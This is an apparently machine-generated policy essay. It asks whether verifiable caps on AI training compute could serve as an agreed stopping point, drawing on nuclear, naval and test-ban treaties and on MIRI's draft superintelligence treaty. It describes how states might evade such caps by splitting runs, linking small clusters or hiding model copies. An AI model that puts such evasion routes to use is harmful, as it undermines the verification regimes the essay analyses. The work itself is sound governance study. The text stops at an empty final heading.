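# Verifiable limits on training compute as a stopping point for AI development

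## Why AI development has no obvious place to stop

A limit on training compute is a proposed form of arms control for artificial intelligence. Participating states would cap the computing power that anyone on their territory may use to train an AI model, and would let one another verify compliance. The cap is meant to create a stopping point, a level of development at which a state can halt, show others that it has halted, and expect rivals to treat it as halted. Most such proposals concern the United States and China, which together have the most capable models and most of the world's AI chips.

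AI development is usually compared to nuclear technology. A country can enrich uranium for power stations, stop well short of a bomb, and convince other governments that it has stopped. The development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at any given time) seems to have no similar stopping point.

### How a state can stop short of a bomb

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while bombs normally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both, so a country with a civilian enrichment plant already owns much of what it would need for a weapon. Reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, offer a second route to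 a weapon.

Once a state has the material, engineers must still turn it into metal, cast it, build a warhead that sets off the chain reaction on demand, and fit the warhead to a missile or an aircraft. This weaponization step is separate and recognizable, and some of it is hard to explain as civilian work. Levite and Dalton (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that casting uranium metal has few peaceful uses, as does enriching uranium above 20 percent.

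A state has nuclear latency if it could build a nuclear weapon soon but has not done so. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count every state that has had a working enrichment or reprocessing capability, a total of 32 since the start of the nuclear age, compared with 10 that obtained weapons. Levite and Dalton use the term only for capabilities that accumulate as a by-product of peaceful or other military programs, with no plan for a bomb. When a government develops the option on purpose, they call it hedging. The broader definition is easier to apply to AI because it does not require knowing a government's intentions.

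A threshold state has nuclear latency and deliberately goes no further. Levite and Dalton say such a state could have at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. They consider a state past the threshold once it has made the cores and the components, even if it hasn't assembled them. Such estimates are imprecise. For Japan, which has reprocessed plutonium since the 1970s and shows little sign of wanting a bomb, analysts' figures have ranged from under six months to two years.

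Some governments advertise their nuclear latency, meaning their ability to build a bomb. In 1977 a Yugoslav general announced that his country had the industrial base it needed, and that whether it built a bomb depended mostly on other countries. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist who describes this case in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that such threats work only when they come with a believable promise not to arm if left alone. Other scholars doubt that latency provides much security at all. Iran supports their view, since Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and again in 2026 while it was still short of a weapon. How much concern latency causes also depends on the state. *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, from New Paradigms Forum, observes that few people worry about Germany's share in the enrichment company URENCO, because Germany is neither close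 to weaponization nor a source of instability.

So the nuclear stopping point is less firm than the simple contrast with AI suggests, and the law does not mark it clearly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to "manufacture" nuclear weapons but does not define the word. According to Levite and Dalton, that ambiguity was part of the bargain, because states would renounce the bomb only if they could keep the option in an emergency. No international body has a mandate to monitor warhead design. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) instead account for fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can go into a bomb's core, because it is the bottleneck that outsiders can best observe and measure. The agency's benchmark for one weapon is 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

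The weaponization step gives other states some time, while the material is something they can measure. AI could have an equivalent of one without the other.

### The argument that AI lacks the gap

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, sets out much of the case (GPT here stands for "general-purpose technology"). In its simplest form the argument has three premises:

1. The same chips, data and algorithms train civilian and military models.
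2. A general model, once trained, needs little further work before armed forces can use it.
3. Outsiders cannot see how capable a model is.

If all three hold, a state that halts at some level of AI development cannot show that it has stopped short of a military capability, and its rivals have little reason to act as though it had.

The claim about shared inputs is the least controversial. A cluster, meaning thousands of chips wired together to work on one job, can run climate models one week and war-planning simulations the next. Hickey draws on two political scientists, Vaynman and Volpe, who ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, and how deeply it is integrated into both sectors. Monitoring is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is deeply integrated, because inspectors then need extensive access to learn anything, and that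 access may expose military secrets. Hickey considers general AI models close to this hardest case.

Events in 2026 gave the claim about further work more support than it had when Hickey wrote. The US military used Claude, a commercial model from the American company Anthropic, during the January operation to capture Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro, according to two sources in Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). Weeks later it used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations in the strikes on Iran, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Olson notes that the same model drafts marketing emails. In January Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, to make the newest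 commercial models available to its forces within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026).

An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how Washington learned of the first Soviet atomic test when weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive dust. Even then, some senior officials doubted the finding. A new AI capability leaves no such trace, and the surprise over the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable models suggests how badly outsiders can misjudge a rival's progress. This problem applies to models that a company or an army keeps to itself, since anyone can test a model sold to the public. The leading developers do have stronger models than the ones they release.

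### What military use still requires

The best reply is that armies do not use chatbots in combat without adapting them. Hickey accepts this and calls the remaining work "convertibility costs": research for specific military uses, joining the model to weapons and sensors, testing it under military conditions, and making it run on existing defense systems. The higher these costs, and the longer the conversion takes, the easier it is to tell a civilian program from a military one. If the costs are high enough, the conversion counts as a weaponization step.

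The American record suggests that they are substantial. Claude reached the battlefield through Maven Smart System, targeting software that grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017. By 2024, one US command's version drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (Forecast International, 2026) reports that GPT-4, an older model, took 18 months to reach Microsoft's cloud for top-secret work. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for *unclassified* work.

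Replacing a model is slow too. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude just before the Iran strikes, after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. More than six months later, the Defense Department was still preparing to move the last of its classified work to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research, had said in the spring that classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on."

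A gap of months is a poor stopping point, although it is real and about as long as the one between a nuclear threshold state and its first device. An army can do most of the integration in advance with an older model and swap in a better one when it arrives, whereas no state can finish a bomb's core before it has the uranium. Part of the delay is also a matter of policy, and Hegseth's memorandum lists testing, certification and security approvals among the "blockers" to remove. Finally, the work is largely software on secret networks, so a rival could not easily tell whether it had begun.

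Some AI systems may need no missile or targeting software to do harm. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) propose a definition of AI weaponization under which a system already counts as weaponized if it can find unknown software flaws and write attacks on them, whatever its developer intended.

Gupta and Reddie's main argument, however, is against using compute as a measure of danger. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models and run them on modest hardware. There is also a Chinese-origin dataset for training software to spot radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. No plausible limit on large training runs would affect either. I take this to mean that a compute agreement could not halt military AI in general, and would have to target the growth in capability of the largest general models.

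### Why chips are countable

Those models come out of training, the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, until it predicts its training data well. Inference is what happens afterwards, when people run the finished model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training process, and the unit is the FLOP, for floating-point operation. A common rule of thumb for language models is

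training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a fragment of text, typically a short word or part of one. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Take a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set its threshold at this same level. Nvidia's H100 chip, a standard yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. The example therefore takes about 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 29,000 H100s working for 100 days. Inference takes far less compute per use, at about two operations per parameter for each token. A much smaller set of chips can therefore run a model once it exists, which is one reason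 to place the limit on training.

Developers use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Each of the small Nvidia computers in Ukraine's drones counts as roughly a fourteenth of an H100. The conversion leaves out differences in memory and in how quickly chips exchange data, both of which matter in large training runs.

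Twenty-nine thousand chips are hard to hide. They need a building, cooling and about 40 megawatts of power, and they come from a very narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each, and only Germany's Zeiss can supply their optics. Centrifuge parts, by comparison, usually have at least one Western, one Russian and one Chinese supplier. The chip supply chain also has a weaker branch in China, where SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei on older machines. A large stock of chips is already in use around the world with little monitoring.

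Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, builds on this dependence on specialized chips. Nuclear treaties allow states to keep civilian material if they declare it and let inspectors check the accounts. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, a similar system for large-scale training would face difficulties no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Gupta and Reddie would answer that governments choose compute because they can count it, and then mistake the count for the danger. That warning is fair, but it also applies to uranium. Levite and Dalton say that judging a nuclear program by its fissile material alone can be very misleading, yet governments still rely on that measure because they have no better one.

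Outsiders might then be able to monitor AI development by counting chips, much as they monitor nuclear programs by counting fissile material. They would still need to know where development should stop. Governments have sometimes had to negotiate that limit for nuclear programs, as they did in the 2015 deal with Iran, which held enrichment far below the level the country's centrifuges could reach. Could an agreement on compute set a limit for AI, given that the technology has no obvious stopping point?

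## What makes an agreed limit hold

Negotiators can write down any number they like, but it becomes a stopping point only if it passes five tests:

1. Recognition: both sides see the same line, and each knows that the other sees it. Otherwise one government's permitted work is the other's violation.
2. Observation: each side can find out whether the other is complying without having to take its word.
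3. Separation: observers can tell permitted work from prohibited work. Finding a factory settles little if the same equipment makes both vaccines and weapons.
4. Time: crossing the line takes long enough for others to notice and respond before the violator has what it wanted.
5. Durability: the line still marks the thing the parties worried about after the technology has changed.

A limit can pass all five tests and still collapse, because a government may stop wanting it. The tests cover only whether a government that wants the limit can safely rely on it.

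### Why some lines are easier to hold

Recognition is difficult. The economist Thomas Schelling studied it with puzzles, including one in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960). Two commanders hold different points on a map. Each wants as much ground as possible, neither wants a battle, and they cannot talk. Each must send troops to occupy a line, and the troops will clash if the lines overlap or leave a gap. The map shows several roads and one river. Most players drew their line exactly along the river, and the fifteen who did not drew fourteen different lines.

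The river is a focal point, an outcome so conspicuous that each player expects the other to choose it and to expect the same in return. A focal point need not be fair. The commander who gets less land accepts the river anyway, because no other line is obvious to both.

Schelling thinks all of this still matters when the parties can talk. In most negotiations, both sides would accept any outcome within some range rather than go without a deal, and both know it. At any point in that range, either side could be pushed back a little further, so neither has a good reason to stand firm there. Bargaining ends when the parties reach a point from which neither expects the other to retreat, and something has to distinguish that point from the others. For example, a negotiator who comes down from 60 percent can stand firm at 50, but if he goes to 49, he looks likely to keep conceding.

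Schelling applied the same reasoning to limits in war. The European powers did not use poison gas on one another's armies in the Second World War. "No gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. In Korea the two sides could recognize a line between atomic weapons and all others, but would have had much more trouble with a limit on the size of atomic weapons. Schelling concluded that such limits have to be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous."

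A compute cap is awkward as an agreed limit because it is a number on a continuous scale. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP does not differ in kind from one trained with slightly less.

Some of Schelling's evidence suggests that a number can become focal because negotiators chose it. He asked 41 people to name the same sum of money without conferring, and 38 of them chose a power of ten. In another puzzle, the owner and the finder of a lost $16 had to agree on a reward without talking, after a respected mediator had suggested a $5 reward to both. All fifteen players wrote $5. Real negotiators also settle on round numbers and on precedents. The countries that funded the United Nations relief agency in the 1940s considered many formulas and ended up with 1 percent of national product. By these standards 10²⁶ is about as focal as a number can be, since it is a power of ten and an American president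 has already used it. But roundness does little to single out one number, since only 12 of the 41 people in the money puzzle picked the same power of ten.

Schelling's strictest claims are about limits that enemies find without talking. A treaty can state the number and the unit, so the parties at least know where the limit is. But if one side goes 10 percent over and the other lets it pass, they have no obvious second limit to fall back on.

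Parties can partly make up for a limit's arbitrariness by consistently respecting it. Schelling argued that the line between nuclear and other weapons rests on a shared expectation, since the smallest nuclear weapons had come to resemble ordinary artillery in their effects. Governments could strengthen that expectation by acting as if the line mattered, or erode it by treating nuclear weapons as just another weapon, and a single use might destroy it. A compute cap could gain authority in the same way if the parties respected one figure for long enough. But they may have to keep changing the figure for the cap to last, and each change would make it clearer that the figure was arbitrary.

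### Missiles, fermenters and data centers

Observation and separation depend on two properties of the technology, which the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, whose framework Hickey applied to AI, call distinguishability (how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses) and integration (how widely both sectors use the technology). *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarizes their conclusion that arms control is most likely to succeed for technologies that are distinguishable and not integrated, and least likely for those that are integrated and not distinguishable.

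*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) repeats an earlier contrast between missiles in silos and biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and visible to satellites. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the plant around it may contain many trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles in the 1970s without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, still has no standing system of verification. Daley adds that negotiations on such a system also failed for ordinary political reasons, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefense and export controls. The nature of the technology made those disputes harder to settle.

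A technology's military and civilian uses can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers tried to freeze their long-range missile forces. Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States demanded extensive inspections, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and a deal followed. With satellites, the distinction became harder to draw. Once a spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to sabotage it, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

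Nuclear technology is a mixed case. Civilian and military enrichment plants are hard to tell apart, but they are isolated from most other activity, so an inspector inside one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why governments tolerate inspectors there. Vaynman and Volpe expect military and civilian AI to be hard to tell apart and highly integrated with other activity, and they suggest rules on how states use AI instead of limits on what they possess. *The Manhattan Trap* also considers arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed.

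Unlike arms control for AI in general, however, a compute cap doesn't require monitors to decide whether a training run is military, because it forbids every run above a certain size, whoever orders it. Hickey observes that distinguishability changes over the course of a technology's development, and a cap takes advantage of this by applying at the stage when the work requires thousands of chips. Monitors do have to tell large training runs from everything else those chips do. The drawback is that the cap restricts civilian research as much as weapons work.

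Daley places frontier compute between missile silos and fermenters. A large cluster is visible, like a silo, but intelligence agencies may share it with commercial customers. A monitor who checks its chips and network traffic could learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Changing where the limit is set does not solve this problem. Coe and Vaynman regard such conflicts between transparency and secrecy as a main reason arms control is rare.

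### The naval limits of 1922

The closest precedent for a compute cap may be the Washington Naval Treaty, in which five powers capped a continuous quantity, the tonnage of their largest warships. The text, which the State Department's series *Foreign Relations of the United States* prints as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these totals:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
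|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers. No new one could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

These figures were good focal points because they reduced to a simple ratio of 5:5:3 among the three main naval powers and came from an American proposal to "stop now." According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, a lecture on the US Navy's planners, that proposal halted construction at about half the level the planners had wanted. The ratio's acceptance also depended on a concession to Japan, whose strategists doubted that 60 percent of American strength was enough. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the treaties, Japan obtained in return a freeze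 on fortifications in the Pacific islands, which would have left an advancing American fleet without forward bases.

The treaty did well on observation and separation. It had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because battleships are built in shipyards and look nothing like freighters. Each government had to report the date it laid each keel and the ship's dimensions. The drafters also dealt with two ways around the limit. Since a ship's weight depends on what it carries, they defined "standard displacement" as the displacement of a ship ready for war, with crew and ammunition but without fuel. They also barred governments from preparing merchant ships in peacetime to be armed, except by stiffening the decks to take guns of up to 6 inches.

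The treaty's parties would also have had time to start building if a rival began building or decided to leave. A navy could replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion and could start on the replacement after seventeen, which implies about three years for construction. A party that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice.

The treaty's weak point was durability. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on the total, so competition shifted to cruisers. By 1925 the head of the US Navy was asking for cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, so the ceiling had become a design target. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit the total, partly because Britain insisted on its superiority in cruiser numbers. A treaty signed in London in 1930 did limit it, giving Japan almost 70 percent of American tonnage in smaller warships overall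 but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers. Japan's prime minister won a ferocious fight over ratification, but a few weeks later he was shot, and he eventually died of his wounds.

Japan then demanded equality with the United States and Britain. Both refused, and Japan's delegates walked out of the last conference on January 15, 1936. Capital ships were also becoming less important by this time. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* notes that the battleships the treaty regulated became the main targets of Japanese aircraft at the start of the Pacific war.

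The system broke down because Japan openly left it, not because anyone built battleships in secret. Japan's navy had come to see the ratio as a danger and an insult. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, fleet strength had become a measure of status as well as safety by the 1930s. A ratio is easy to recognize, but it also ranks the countries that sign it. Any compute agreement that gave the United States a larger allowance than China would have the same defect.

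### The test ban of 1963

The nuclear test ban negotiations show what happens when a limit fails on separation. From 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the air or under water, but seismographs could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. The obvious remedy was to send inspectors to suspicious sites.

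The parties then haggled over how many visits to allow. According to a chronology TIME published in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three a year in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer the next year, saying the West wanted to send in "NATO spies." According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted inspections again in a letter to President Kennedy on December 19, 1962, but the Soviet Union would allow no more than two or three. The United States had by then begun to lower its number, and it stopped at seven in February 1963.

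The American government held that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, and that seven inspections a year were necessary to deter them. The Harvard Crimson reported this position in March 1963 and thought that better seismology had already made it look unwarranted. The American concern did have a technical basis, because a bomb set off inside a large enough cavity produces a weaker signal. But Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, regards both three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. Both numbers were also poor focal points, as was the midpoint of five, which nobody had a particular reason to insist on. Disagreements about inspection procedures and treaty language were further obstacles.

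The negotiators gave up on banning underground nuclear tests and banned the rest. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. The final talks in Moscow took 12 days.

The limited ban meets every criterion. "No explosions in the atmosphere, under water or in space" is a rule like "no gas," with no quantity to argue about. Outsiders can observe a violation, and very little else looks like one. A violator would gain only what it could learn from a test or two before its rivals resumed their own testing. The line has kept its meaning for more than sixty years. Schelling had predicted that agreeing on a test ban, or even discussing one at length, would have the added benefit of reinforcing the sense that nuclear weapons are a class apart.

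The ban did not slow the arms race. The National Security Archive concludes that it helped both superpowers develop new weapons by making underground testing routine. As with the cruisers, the parties shifted to the closest alternative the agreement did not cover. They had chosen a limit they could verify over the one that would have mattered more, and the parties to a compute agreement could easily do the same.

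### A compute cap on its own

Suppose the United States and China signed a one-sentence treaty forbidding any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, with no inspectors, no special functions in the chips and no limit on how many chips each country could own. On its face, this cap would fully meet only the recognition test and would meet the observation test about halfway. It would need additional mechanisms to meet the separation and time tests. To meet the durability test, it would have to be revised regularly, however closely it was monitored.

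The case for observing computing power is that it is physical. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium, on the grounds that governments can directly control chips but not data or algorithms. This is persuasive for large data centers, which a satellite can find and whose power supply it can perhaps estimate. But a satellite cannot count the operations in a training run. Daley suggests that counting them would require logs from the operators or chips that can certify how their owners used them.

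Inspectors would have trouble telling forbidden training from permitted computing, much as seismologists had trouble telling nuclear tests from earthquakes. A data center draws a great deal of power whether it is serving millions of users or training a forbidden model. An operator could also split a large run among several sites, none of which would raise suspicion on its own. Inspectors would therefore need access to records inside the data center, which again raises the problem of protecting secrets.

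How long a violation takes depends on how many chips the violator owns. With 290,000 H100s, ten times as many as in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about ten days instead of 100, if the larger cluster works as efficiently. A cap on the size of a run doesn't limit how many chips a developer owns, so on its own it guarantees no particular amount of warning. Late detection is also worse for models than it was for ships, because a finished model is a file and its owner can hide copies. Daley writes that a system which detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." The Washington treaty, by contrast, gave its parties eighteen months to finish scrapping the ships they had to give up, and anyone could see whether they had done it.

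*Superintelligence Strategy* cites a correlation of over 95 percent between training compute and scores on standard benchmarks. This supports using compute as a measure, but it does not show that a given amount of compute will produce the same capability five years later. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, which is why Baker says that a threshold would ideally come down over time. Developers can also get new abilities from a finished model by giving it more computing power when it answers. Daley therefore treats a compute threshold as a temporary warning indicator. In the agreement Daley examines, states could still train above the threshold if they declared the runs and accepted monitoring. The naval powers scheduled their review of new technology for eight years after the treaty took effect, which would be far too long for AI.

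An agreement can begin before its verification system is complete. In Baker's review of nuclear verification, each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The strongest systems have no known major failures, but their predecessors do. Iraq came close to a bomb in the 1980s and early 1990s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. A weak first agreement on compute could lead to a better one, but governments would be unwise to rely on it in the meantime.

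Even recognizing when a limit has been reached requires agreed definitions. The naval powers had to agree whether to include fuel before they could measure a ship's tonnage. The parties to a compute cap would have to decide whether further training of an existing model counts toward that model's total, and when several smaller runs count as one large one.

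## What a compute agreement would limit

A compute agreement could limit the compute used in one training run, the chips a party holds or links together, the measured capability of its models, or AI research itself. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), limits training runs, chips and research together because a party held back by only one of these limits could keep advancing by another route. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race toward AI far more capable than people.

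### Runs, chips, capability and research

A limit on training runs restricts how much computation can go into a new model. The usual argument for it relies on large clusters being visible. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that frontier training requires compute, and that the amount required has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. To enforce the limit, monitors must know what the chips were doing, sometimes over several months, and add up the computation from every site that contributed.

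Even perfect enforcement would miss gains from better algorithms and from extra compute at inference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) objects that nearly every major AI regulation assumes progress comes mainly from larger pretraining runs, and that recent events have undermined the assumption. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data.)

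A limit on chips is easier to check than a limit on training runs, because monitors need to know how many chips a party has, where they are and how they are connected, but not what is running on them. A limit on chips also slows down any violation. But inference uses the same chips, so a limit tight enough to rule out large training runs would also rule out much of today's ordinary use of AI.

Governments' real concern is capability, which Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit directly. They propose limiting compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A capability limit therefore depends on testing models during or after training, when they may already have exceeded the limit, and on developers handing over every model they have. It would, however, catch a dangerous model trained with very little compute.

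A limit on research would slow the improvements in method that a compute cap misses. Compliance would also be the hardest to observe, because a researcher can have an idea without a data center. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest getting around this by limiting the compute that companies spend on research into more capable models. In their example, a company cuts this research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and gives most of the difference to its customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

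Auditors would have to confirm what each company's chips were doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every restriction on AI research needs such audits, since a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A limit on research would therefore also require an inventory of chips.

### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

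MIRI's draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the draft sets its limits far below any level its authors expect to be dangerous. It treats any unauthorized development beyond those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever purpose the developer claims.

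The draft has three compute thresholds:

- Parties ban every new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it in advance, submit the code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no approval.
- Parties ban post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is any training after a model's pretraining, and the term covers all further training of models that predate the agreement.

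The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP was slightly below the compute used to train some of the best models of mid-2025. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for example. Scher and colleagues expected models below the ceiling to be safe with the algorithms of that time, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. They also argue that setting the ceiling too high is the worse mistake, because it could be catastrophic, while setting it too low would rule out some useful models.

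Monitoring would start at 10²² FLOP because hobbyists would be unlikely to reach that threshold by accident, and because models trained with that much compute had so far appeared harmless. Supervising training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would also let the coalition track how much capability developers were getting from a given amount of compute, which it would need to know to adjust the thresholds.

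Post-training has a separate limit because many existing models already exceed the ceiling. By MIRI's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters. Governments cannot recall these models through a treaty, but they can still try to stop people from substantially improving them.

The draft had to define how to measure compute, as the naval powers did for ships with standard displacement. Chips perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers. The draft therefore counts the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its total by changing the number format.

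The draft is less clear about successive runs on the same model. Its ban applies to each post-training run, and its article on training has no rule for adding up their compute. Every run above 10²² FLOP needs the inspectors' consent, so they could close this gap by refusing to approve the second run. A real treaty should probably include a rule for adding up runs, because otherwise the parties would argue about each case.

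Scher and colleagues defend numerical limits in general by pointing to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The treaty is a fair precedent for agreeing on an arbitrary number, but it also shows that agreeing on how to verify one can take many years. It did not enter into force until 1990, after the two governments had agreed on how to measure the size of each other's tests.

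### Which clusters a party must register

The thresholds for training runs would mean little if parties could keep large clusters out of sight. MIRI's draft therefore requires every "covered chip cluster" to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The original version covered any set of chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s, provided that the chips met one of three conditions:

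- They are in the same place.
- The connections between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
- They work together over a network.

Three standard servers with eight H100s each would count if they were in the same building. Almost no home internet connection reaches the bandwidth figure, so ordinary users are unlikely to exceed it.

Sixteen is a very small number. The authors chose it partly because of how long 16 H100s would take to reach the other thresholds. Using 8-bit numbers and half of the chips' peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic, they calculate:

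10²² FLOP ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second) ≈ 7.3 days

The same chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. An unregistered cluster could therefore reach the level where monitoring begins, but reaching the ceiling would be very difficult. Cost was another consideration, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many.

A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find data centers with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100, and they admit that their proposed limit of 16 would be hard to police. They also say the coalition might have to lower it to eight. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that 16 is already twice the number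 the book described as clearly safe.

MIRI has since tightened the definition because someone could link small clusters, each below the limit, into a large one. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a second limit to address this. The current draft also covers any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of evading the agreement by linking small clusters.

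The registration rule lets owners keep all their chips in declared facilities and go on running existing models. A declared cluster of 100,000 H100s, working at the 40 percent of peak speed assumed earlier, could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. At those sites the agreement depends entirely on monitors knowing what the chips are doing, and the draft requires owners to switch off any chips that monitors cannot check well enough. The draft also lets the coalition limit the production of new chips so that no party can stockpile them for a quick exit.

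### The ban on research

MIRI's draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose models;
- training methods that would work outside monitored facilities or evade the thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The agreement would restrict research on more efficient chips partly because a cluster of them uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general capabilities. A technical body would sort the restricted research into work that may continue under supervision and work that must stop. Parties also could not fund, teach or publish the work that must stop.

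The restrictions on research are the most intrusive part of the draft, which says that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It includes them because, if algorithms kept improving, monitors would eventually have to watch ordinary consumer computers.

Inspectors can enforce part of the ban through the training limits. Any run above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code is evidence of forbidden research. For the rest, the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers, auditors inside high-risk organizations and checks on where former AI researchers work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

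That argument has become weaker. It assumes that people do the research. The draft says that as of August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much, but leading developers now give their models a growing share of this work. A government could track every senior researcher and still miss a cluster of permitted models working on better training methods. The draft anticipates this problem and warns that supervising inference would require more invasive controls.

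There is legal precedent for such restrictions, though courts haven't settled whether it is constitutional. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

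### Plan A: a pause at a level of capability

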